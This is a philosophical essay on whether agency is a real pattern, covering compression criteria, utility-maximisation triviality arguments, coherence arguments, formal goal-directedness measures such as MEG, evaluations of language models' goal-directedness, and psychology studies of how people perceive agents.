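McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that if any pattern is real, all of them are. We can describe any data as any pattern we like plus a remainder. For example, we can describe one of Dennett's frames as a set of bars with some exceptions, or as a picture of a cat with many more exceptions. McAllister reasons that the world caused all the data, so something in the world must have caused each part, including the cat. What scientists call noise depends on what they are studying. Astronomers ignored the lines that ozone in the atmosphere left in their records of starlight, but another researcher later used those lines to find out how ozone levels had changed over the twentieth century.

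If McAllister is right, the lectern's desire to stay where it is is as real as Ella's desire for lobster, and we learn almost nothing by calling agency a real pattern.

Dennett can answer that describing the frame as a cat saves no bits. McAllister responds that savings depend on noise, which has nothing to do with the pattern itself. If other causes produced enough noise to swamp a pattern with a genuine cause, some bogus pattern might give the shorter description, even though the genuine cause was still there. This is a good objection if a real pattern has to be evidence of a particular cause, as McAllister assumes. But Dennett requires only that the data allow a shorter description, and he already accepts that the bars disappear at 50% noise. He must also accept, however, that a system could contain a mechanism for pursuing a goal and still not count as an agent, if noise removed every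 trace of the goal from its behaviour. Many realists would find that hard to believe.

In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen (2024) replies to objections of this kind, in which critics invent perverse patterns that satisfy the definition. Andersen thinks the definition was never supposed to exclude such patterns, and that scientists' methods should do so. This seems reasonable, but it means that the definition is easy to satisfy. To defend the claim that a system is an agent, we would have to show that describing it in terms of beliefs and desires works better than simpler descriptions.

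In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez offer a formal way to exclude some unnecessary patterns. K(D), the Kolmogorov complexity of the data D, is the length of the shortest program that prints D. K(D | P) is the length of the shortest program that prints D when given the pattern P as input. If K(D | P) is smaller than K(D), P carries information about the data.

Their example starts with three random strings of 200 megabytes each. They join the strings together and repeat the result, giving 1,200 megabytes of data. The shortest program for the data is about 600 megabytes long. A program that can use the first string needs only about 400, so that string is a useful pattern. But so does a program that can use the first string with 200 megabytes of junk attached. An earlier criterion from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, as Suñé and Martínez reconstruct it, wrongly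 counts the padded string as a real pattern too. The repair is to call a pattern Q dispensable if some other pattern P meets two conditions:

1. K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P), so Q adds nothing to what P already provides.
2. K(P) < K(Q), so P is simpler.

A pattern is then real if there is some set of data that it carries information about and for which it is not dispensable.

This test rules out the lectern's supposed beliefs and desires, since "it stays where it is" gives us all the information they would and is simpler. It does not settle whether Jones or Brown is right about Ella, because each is right about some of her choices that the other gets wrong, so neither account is dispensable. Suñé and Martínez also admit that anyone could make a random string count as real by writing it out twice and calling the result data. They require the data to come from actual research, but leave open what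 exactly that means.

### Codebooks and the inside of the head

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse thinks compression is too weak a test of whether a pattern is real, because people often have to interpret data before they can find the pattern in them. The Santa Fe Institute, describing his work, gives the example of researchers who scanned a dead salmon and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They did this to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into scans. Millhouse proposes that the more complex the interpretation a pattern needs, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

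This is a useful addition to Dennett's criterion. To read the chess moves in the Game of Life, an observer needs a codebook that gives the move for each stream of gliders, but one fairly short codebook works for every game. Someone could also read a chess game into the waves on a beach, but they would need a new codebook entry for each wave, so the game would come from the codebook. Dennett makes a similar point about naming. A sender can't reduce a 900-bit frame to one bit by calling it "F", because a system with a name for every possible frame would need names of up to 900 bits.

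In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), Millhouse also questions whether high-level models are compressed descriptions of a system's detailed behaviour. There is reason to doubt this for beliefs and desires. Knowing that Ella wants lobster does not let anyone reconstruct her tongue movements as she orders it. It can shorten a record of what she orders, but someone has to choose to record her orders rather than her tongue movements before anyone can measure the compression.

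Fodor holds that the pattern we see in people's behaviour is real only if a cleaner version of it exists in the brain, written in the language of thought. A short description of the behaviour is not enough. On his view, slips and errors make the behaviour messier than the version in the brain. Dennett points out that he made his own frames this way, by printing perfect bars and adding noise.

Dennett then made similar bars by almost the opposite process. He scattered black dots around five centres, with no edges. A program repeatedly picked a random column three dots high and gave all three dots the majority colour. Fairly sharp edges appeared, though nothing in the program specified where they should go. So we can't conclude from a neat pattern in behaviour that there is a neater version of it inside. Dennett suggests that beliefs seem as definite as sentences partly because people have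 to put them into words. He also notes that a bird's wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, supports Dennett with an example from physics. Physicists can describe a box of water entirely in terms of atoms, without mentioning a fluid, but they don't doubt that the box contains one. Wallace thinks people can likewise have beliefs even if no particular part of the brain corresponds to each belief. But Wallace expects scientists to be able to explain how the brain makes the intentional stance work.

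This shows that successful prediction doesn't require the inner sentences that Fodor describes, but Dennett acknowledges that it doesn't prove Fodor wrong. Agency might still require some other kind of inner organisation. A machine that looked up every response in a gigantic table would lack that organisation, however well we could predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance.

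## The objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function

Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent as a system that maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This looks like a precise version of Dennett's idea, with a utility function in place of desires. But a simple argument suggests that the description fits almost everything:

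1. Every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action after the same history) is optimal for some utility function.
2. A system is an agent if its policy is optimal for some utility function.
3. So every system with a deterministic policy is an agent, lecterns included, and the word "agent" marks no distinction between them.

### A utility function for a faulty robot

We can prove premise 1 by constructing a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the system does what it in fact does at each step, and 0 to every other history. The system always gets 1, and no policy can get more.

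Suppose a faulty toy robot turns left when someone switches it on. A lamp then lights up with probability 0.3. If it does, the robot turns right, and otherwise it turns left again. There are eight possible histories, each consisting of a turn, a lamp state and a second turn. We give utility 1 to "left, lamp lit, right" and "left, lamp dark, left", and 0 to the other six.

| First turn | Turn if lamp is lit | Turn if lamp is dark | Expected utility |
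|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Left | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |
| Left | Left | Left | 0.7 |
| Left | Right | Right | 0.3 |
| Left | Left | Right | 0 |
| Right | Either | Either | 0 |

The robot's own policy is the only one that scores 1, so by this measure the robot is a perfect agent whose goal is to make exactly these turns. The method uses only the robot's policy, so it also works for a thermostat, a broken thermostat or a stone.

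### Attributing beliefs as well as goals

An observer who attributes desires to a system usually attributes beliefs too. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a sharper theorem that covers both. They combine the goal and the believed environment, which doesn't have to resemble the real one, in one mathematical object. This object responds to the system's actions with new inputs and sometimes with a success signal that the system can't see. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability of at least one success. They prove that a policy is *uniquely* optimal for some such object exactly when it is deterministic.

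A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), gives the proof. For any deterministic policy, it uses an environment that gives random inputs and a 3/4 chance of success at every step, for as long as the system follows the policy. After one wrong action, success becomes impossible. A system that never departs from the policy will succeed eventually with probability 1, while one that always goes wrong at the third step gets only three chances, so it fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Any other departure also carries some risk of failure.

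A random policy can't be uniquely optimal. If a system tosses a coin to choose between left and right, its chance of success is the average of the chances it would have by always going left and by always going right. An average can't be higher than both, so one of those policies does at least as well as the coin.

This would give absurd results as a test of agency. A stone would pass, while a coding agent that draws its tokens at random would fail unless its developers made it always choose the most probable token. McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it undermines the hope of recognising agents by whether their behaviour is optimal for something.

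The theorem compares each policy with all possible policies, and the result can change if the system has limited abilities. An example in the companion paper is a driver who wants to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether they have passed any exits. If the driver turns off at each exit with probability p, they succeed with probability p(1 − p). This is highest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2, so the best policy for a driver with no memory is random. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may help explain why some attributions of goals are better than others.

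### A reward of zero

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a reward function from behaviour, and they face a related problem. If the reward is zero whatever happens, every policy earns the same amount, so every policy is optimal. The toy robot's turns therefore fit a reward function that favours exactly those turns, but they also fit one that is zero everywhere. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that agency is relative to an observer's choices. It traces the result to Stuart Russell's work in 1998 and to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

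Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one would rule out a reward of zero but still allow rewards arbitrarily close to zero, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of notes on Ng and Russell's paper, explains. Dividing every reward by a million doesn't change which policy is best.

### Why being optimal is not enough

Premise 2 is the weak point. Being optimal for some utility function is too easy to be sufficient for agency, and agency doesn't require being optimal for a *sensible* one. A chess program that blunders isn't playing optimally, but we can still predict most of its moves by supposing that it wants to win.

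Dennett's point that a lectern's supposed desire to stay put gives us no new predictions also applies to the toy robot's utility function. We had to know all the robot's turns before we could write the function. If we had only seen the robot with the lamp dark, we could not have filled in the utilities for histories with the lamp lit. If we instead guess that the robot wants to reach a charger, we can predict that it will go round a box put in its way, and that prediction could be wrong.

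Dennett also thinks that an observer who attributes a bizarre desire to a system must give a special explanation of how the system came to have it. There is no such explanation of why a robot would want to turn left and then right under a lit lamp.

This standard excludes the lectern, but it still admits some things that most people would refuse to call agents. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, so Dennett could protect his water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path. This predicts what lightning will do in a new arrangement, and Dennett accepts that the strategy works a little even here. His answer to the triviality argument therefore makes agency a matter of degree, at least near the bottom of the scale. Lightning's "desire" predicts one kind of event, while a chess program's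 desire to win helps predict its moves in a vast number of positions.

McGregor and colleagues largely agree. They doubt that it will ever be useful to explain a real agent as believing that it must act exactly as it does or fail. They also acknowledge that their framework provides no way to rank one attribution above another.

### Restricting the utility functions

Another response keeps the idea of optimality but allows only some utility functions. For example, we could penalise complicated ones. If the toy robot reacted to twenty lamp signals in a row without any pattern, its utility function would have to cover more than a million sequences of signals, whereas "reach the charger" would stay the same length. Ng and Russell used a penalty of this kind. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, it favours reward functions that are zero in all but a few states, and researchers can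 adjust its strength.

The simplest reward function is zero everywhere, and every behaviour maximises it. A penalty on complexity therefore has to be balanced against some other requirement, such as that the reward should clearly favour the observed behaviour over the alternatives, and someone has to decide how much weight each gets.

We could also require a system's goals to concern its surroundings rather than its own actions. We could then no longer say that the robot wants to make certain turns, but we also couldn't say that a dancer wants to perform certain steps. It's unclear how to apply the rule to a chat model, since producing text is both its action and the outcome that users care about.

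This rule also doesn't exclude the construction that McGregor and colleagues use, in which the goal is an event in the environment and the policy is built into the supposed belief that one wrong action makes success impossible. To exclude it, we would have to restrict beliefs as well, perhaps by assuming that the system knows what its environment is really like. But then we could never explain behaviour by a false belief. We couldn't say, for example, that the model running a vending machine offered to deliver goods in person because it believed it was human.

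Each of these repairs adds a choice that the behaviour doesn't determine. Critics conclude that whether something has a goal depends on the person choosing. That conclusion seems hasty, because some choices lead to much better predictions than others. One family of methods, based on maximum entropy, measures goal-directedness by predictive success. Still, anyone who says that a system maximises utility should say which utility functions they allow.

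### Wanting to lose and planning badly

Appealing to simplicity faces a deeper problem if the system may be irrational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's biases and turns R into a policy, p(R). They assume that the observer, who has to infer both R and p from the policy, already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

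Take a chess player who usually plays well but sometimes blunders. All these descriptions produce exactly the same moves:

- The player wants to win and plans well, with certain weaknesses.
- The player wants nothing, and the planner produces these moves whatever the reward.
- The player gets a reward of 1 for making each move that they in fact make, and always picks the move with the highest immediate reward.
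- The player gets a reward of −1 for each of those moves, and always picks the move with the lowest immediate reward.
- The player wants to lose, and plans so perversely that they usually win.

We might expect the sensible description to be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (shortest program length). Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can calculate the policy from them, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The descriptions that mention neither winning nor losing consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, which makes them about as simple as possible. The player who wants to lose is almost exactly as complex as the player who wants to win, because turning one description into the other takes only two minus signs. (These claims assume a reasonable programming language.)

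Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove, that the sensible description is more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to include the size of the bias for each product.

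"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Dennett makes an assumption of this kind when he starts by treating the system as rational, which excludes the player who wants to lose. A strong realist might look for the answer inside the system instead, which may help but still requires assumptions. A programmer can write a chess program that scores how good each position is and picks the highest score, or one that scores how bad each position is and picks the lowest. Nobody would say that the second program wants to lose. But when we take its score to measure what the program wants to avoid, we are already assuming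 that a system generally wants what its choices promote.

The result damages Dennett's view less than it may seem to. If the player is good, the shortest way to specify all their moves is probably to describe a search for winning positions and then list the exceptions. Someone who claims that the player wants nothing and "just makes these moves" would still need that search to specify the moves. The pattern is therefore still there, but we can't use simplicity to decide how to divide it between what the player wants and how well the player plans.

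### Coherence arguments

The triviality argument also came up in an online debate about whether advanced AI will pursue goals. According to coherence arguments, anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility follows a dominated strategy, one that some other strategy never does worse than and sometimes beats. From this, some people inferred that highly capable AI systems will be goal-directed. Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this doesn't follow, since any behaviour maximises some utility function.

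Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the objection with someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back where they started, with less money, but may have wanted the trip. If utilities can attach to whole histories, no sequence of choices can prove that someone wasted anything. Richard Ngo sided with Shah. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply on the same forum, calls the argument technically sound but criticises it for missing an important connection between coherence and goals.

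Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but points out that a system may also have internal preferences that conflict. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars are behaving identically, but we would expect the couple who disagree to drive off once they settle the argument.

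Grace's other example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they originally got for $5. We could invent a utility function that this sequence maximises. But if the program works by comparing gym access with money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standard. The program or its developers then have a reason to change it. Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on average, without ruling out any behaviour.

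On this view, saying that a system "maximises utility" has content because the utility function has to match preferences the system really has. A strong realist can easily accept that. An interpretivist would need to show that attributing the conflicting preferences improves predictions, for instance about what the program will buy next. Grace admits that it isn't obvious what inside a system counts as a preference, and that coherence arguments may not apply to a system with only tendencies to behave in certain ways.

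## Measuring how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour

Any behaviour fits some utility function, so an interpretivist needs to know how much better we can predict a system by attributing a goal to it than by using other methods. Several research groups have tried to measure this.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a device, by specifying which outputs follow which inputs, with describing it as an agent, by specifying what it is trying to achieve and working out the outputs from that. The device description is better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The two descriptions are about equally simple for a thermostat. The agent description is much simpler for the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, because the device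 description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights.

The comparison uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The observer first treats the two descriptions as equally likely. Let A be the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent description, and B its probability under the device description. After the observation, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + B). Each description's probability is spread over many specific hypotheses, so a description that could fit any behaviour gains little support from fitting the one observed.

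Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a gridworld with four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons, but it sometimes makes a mistake. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in the square ahead, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The table gives −ln A and −ln B, so a lower figure means a better prediction.

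| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The path to the magenta balloon favours the agent description over the device description by about 940 to 1. The method assigns a 92% probability that the random moves came from a device, even though neither description predicts them well, because it includes only these two descriptions.

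The result can also depend on what the observer thinks agents are like. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back for a different one. The device description scored 64.5. The agent description scored 30.3, a better fit, if agents could change their goals, but 92.1, a worse fit, if they couldn't. Observers who disagree about whether agents can change their goals would therefore classify the same path differently. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

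They also point out a problem that recalls Nozick's Martians. If the observer has unlimited computing power, the possible devices include a program that takes any goal and calculates how to pursue it. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, the length of that program. They suggest penalising devices for computing time. Almost everything might then look like an agent, so they also suggest penalising complicated goals.

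### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can smell where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. They measure its goal-directedness like this:

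1. Draw up a causal model of the situation. Here it has three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose which variable to treat as the system's decision, and a utility function for it to pursue. Here the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each average utility that the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of imaginary mice that pursue cheese with different degrees of competence and have no other habits.
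4. Find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one, and subtract the score of someone who guesses at random.

In symbols, the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the policies from step 3, and D ranges over the system's decisions. Pa_D is what the system can observe when it makes decision D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options it has for that decision. E_π is an average over what the real system does.

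For a single decision, the policies in step 3 choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures competence. A mouse with β = 0 moves at random, and it gets the cheese more reliably as β increases.

Suppose the real mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best match has β = ln 2, which makes e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Its average log-probability for the real mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing averages ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats). A mouse that always goes to the cheese can be predicted perfectly, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or one bit.

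The 80% mouse has an MEG of 0.28 bits. A sender would save the same number of bits per dot on one of Dennett's pictures of black bars if 20% of the dots were noise, so MEG is a fairly direct measure of how real a pattern is in his sense.

Multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how unlikely it is that the behaviour is unrelated to the cheese, and note that anyone who dislikes this result can add a minus sign. If the system's possible goals are unknown, a program can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour.

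### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A simulated figure starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. The other squares in the top row are a cliff, and with probability 0.3 the wind blows the figure one square further up than its move would have taken it. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

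The best policy scored 37.8 nats for this reward. A policy that departed from it at random with probability 0.1 scored only 2.4, and one that did so with probability 0.5 scored 0.20. When the program instead searched for the most predictive utility function, using a small neural network to represent it, the policy with probability 0.1 scored 26.1. So an observer who knew which reward that policy was built around would have got a much lower score than one who fitted a reward to its behaviour. This is probably because the formula assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, whereas these policies made mistakes regardless of how much reward they lost.

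In the other experiment, the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four. The best policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 for the reward they were optimising. The decline makes sense because many policies achieve an easy goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for it, but this doesn't explain the slight rise at the end. The search found utility functions that scored between 32.1 and 35.4 at every goal size. The figure always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching those particular squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

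### What the score depends on

If the observer lets a system's possible goals include its own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave actions out, and think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own output text would tell us little. Conversely, leaving out the variable that the system actually pursues can make a highly goal-directed system look aimless.

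A high score may also leave it unclear which goal the system has. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. The mouse can eat the cheese only if it is in the same square, so its score for being in that square is at least as high as its score for eating the cheese.

Scores also change with the situation. Two almost identical policies may get very different scores if their first steps differ and lead them to spend their time in different parts of the grid. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may only be correlated with the system's real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment to distinguish the two goals, as Kenton and colleagues do in a causal test for agents. The calculation also requires running many policies in the environment,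 which may be infeasible for large systems.

### Reading beliefs from a machine's states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, don't compare predictions at all. They assume that we already know how a system works inside, and ask whether we can consistently read its internal states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state of the surroundings is hidden and the agent has to infer it from its inputs. A system counts as solving one if we can assign a belief to each of its internal states so that:

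1. whenever an input changes the internal state, the new belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input;
2. the output in each state is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

In their example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief that a hidden switch (as we might picture it) is in position 1 rather than position 2. The machine outputs action 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0, so the machine is "certain" of position 2 and takes action 1. In the decision problem they attribute to it, the switch then has an even chance of moving to position 1. The machine next receives a signal that has probability 1/5 if the switch is now in position 1 and 3/5 if it is in position 2. A rational observer who received this signal would assign position 1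 a probability of (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25. The machine's rule also changes its number from 0 to 0.25.

Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent, not correct, so there need not be any switch, and an agent can be completely wrong about its surroundings. Their definition should appeal to realists more than a predictive score does, because it depends on the machine's internal workings. However, they define an agent as a system *together with* an interpretation, and one system may have several interpretations.

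The test is also too lenient in one respect, since a lectern passes it. We can describe the lectern as facing a problem with only one hidden state, in which doing nothing is always best. The test is too strict in another respect, since it rules out any system that updates its beliefs only approximately, which would presumably exclude people and most trained networks.

### Do language models try as hard as they can?

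A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't really pursuing the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result the model would get by using its abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, the model scores 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

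The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the models could measure them any number of times, with random errors of about 10%. To estimate R_c, the researchers asked each model to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size for every block and stacked the two that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build those towers despite interference from random actions and passages from Wikipedia. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

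Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built the towers without taking any. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not come close to eliminating the shortfall.

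Longer conversations can make models perform worse, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, which makes it less likely that length alone explains the shortfall.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. The evidence is suggestive, but all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before. A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, and a model with the goal of finishing quickly will take fewer measurements. An interpretivist could predict its behaviour better by attributing that goal to it.

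A more recent experiment shows how a second attribution can improve on the first. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate to a goal square on text maps. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which counts against some device-like explanations, such as a habit of moving right.

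The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were wrong, but 75% of those took it towards the key. When a map had two equally short routes with a key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal therefore predicts most of what it does, and adding that it is drawn to keys predicts many of the exceptions.

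When the researchers hid parts of the map until the model had seen them, it did badly, often retracing its steps or heading for known dead ends. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes. An observer who had seen only these runs might have doubted that either model was trying to reach the goal.

### Evidence of a goal, or the goal itself?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that scores like these can't measure an objective property and show only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their examples is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. No route is better than any other, so MEG is zero however the mouse behaves. In another, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think this result depends on how we set up the model, but the formula again gives zero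 if every route has the same utility.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or to stop being hungry. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all of these goals predict the same moves. We can separate some of them by adding a yellow sponge or feeding the mouse beforehand, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. They also point out that MEG treats the system as the only agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to predict what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for language-model agents that deal with people or each other.

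The scores are relative to a choice of variables and utility function, just as a suitcase's speed is relative to a frame of reference. They are not arbitrary, because anyone who makes the same choice will get a score of 0.19 for the 80% mouse.

A realist can accept the score as evidence of a goal, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. MacDermott and colleagues base MEG on Dennett's view, but they too describe it as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, and they warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. For an interpretivist, having a goal just means that the goal predicts the system's behaviour well. That seems to imply that the mouse stops wanting cheese when someone takes the cheese away. An interpretivist can avoid this by counting how the mouse *would* behave in other mazes, but then they must also treat the score from any single maze as only evidence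 of a goal.

The two sides could disagree about a machine that looks up its moves in a gigantic table, even if they had a score for every possible maze. MEG depends only on the policy, so it gives this machine the same score as a robot that plans its route and makes the same moves. A realist can say that only the planning robot has a goal.

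## How people recognise agents, and how reliable this is for AI

People usually decide that a cat wants its dinner without calculating anything. They seem to see it from how the cat moves. Much of our use of the intentional stance is similarly fast and hardly deliberate. But something can look as if it has a goal even though predictions based on that goal would fail, and it can also pursue a goal that people don't notice from its appearance or movement.

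### Triangles, hands and wolves

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The researchers showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. The exception wrote about a triangle entering a rectangle, but she called the triangle "he" by the end.

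The researchers told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the "house" because it was afraid or wanted protection. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One woman wrote about a prisoner and an executioner, and another about parents arguing over a child. People seem to see agents more readily than they agree on what the agents want. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of later research, animations of only 13 to 23 seconds can also convey rich stories, and not just about conflict.

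Heider and Simmel did not set out to test whether these descriptions were correct. A viewer who thinks the large triangle is chasing the others may well predict the next few seconds of the film. But that viewer should also expect the triangle to go round an obstacle placed in its way, which a piece of cardboard won't do. Describing the triangle as chasing the others helps predict its movement only while the shapes follow the film-makers' plan.

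Infants can't describe what they see, so psychologists measure how long they look, on the assumption that they look longer at something unexpected. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) describes an experiment that Amanda Woodward published in 1998 with infants aged six and nine months. The infants watched a person reach for one of two objects, and then the objects swapped places. They looked longer when the person reached to the same place for the other object than when she reached to a new place for the original one. They had apparently paid more attention to what she reached for than to where her hand went. Nine-month-olds who saw a rod instead of a hand touch the object did not show this pattern. Applin and Kibbe (2019) describe a later study in which 11-month-olds looked towards a person's goal before the person reached for it, so infants can use goals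 to predict actions as well as to react to them.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues (1995) used circles instead of a hand. Infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. When the researchers removed the barrier, the infants looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across, though they had never seen it go straight. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with no barrier in its way showed no such preference. The first group seem to have expected the circle to take the most efficient path available, which is a simple form of Dennett's assumption that agents are rational.

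In *The psychophysics of chasing* (2009), Gao, Newman and Scholl compared what people saw with what was happening. A "wolf" disc pursued a "sheep" disc among others that moved at random, and the researchers varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from a direct line to the sheep. People noticed the chase easily when the wolf headed almost straight for the sheep, but often missed it when the wolf strayed further, even though it was still in pursuit. Gao, McCarthy and Scholl later produced the opposite mistake. People saw dart shapes as hunting a disc when the darts always pointed at it, even though they moved at random.

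### Working backwards from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, suggested that people attribute goals by running a planner in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer sees what someone does and asks which goal would have made a roughly rational agent do it:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

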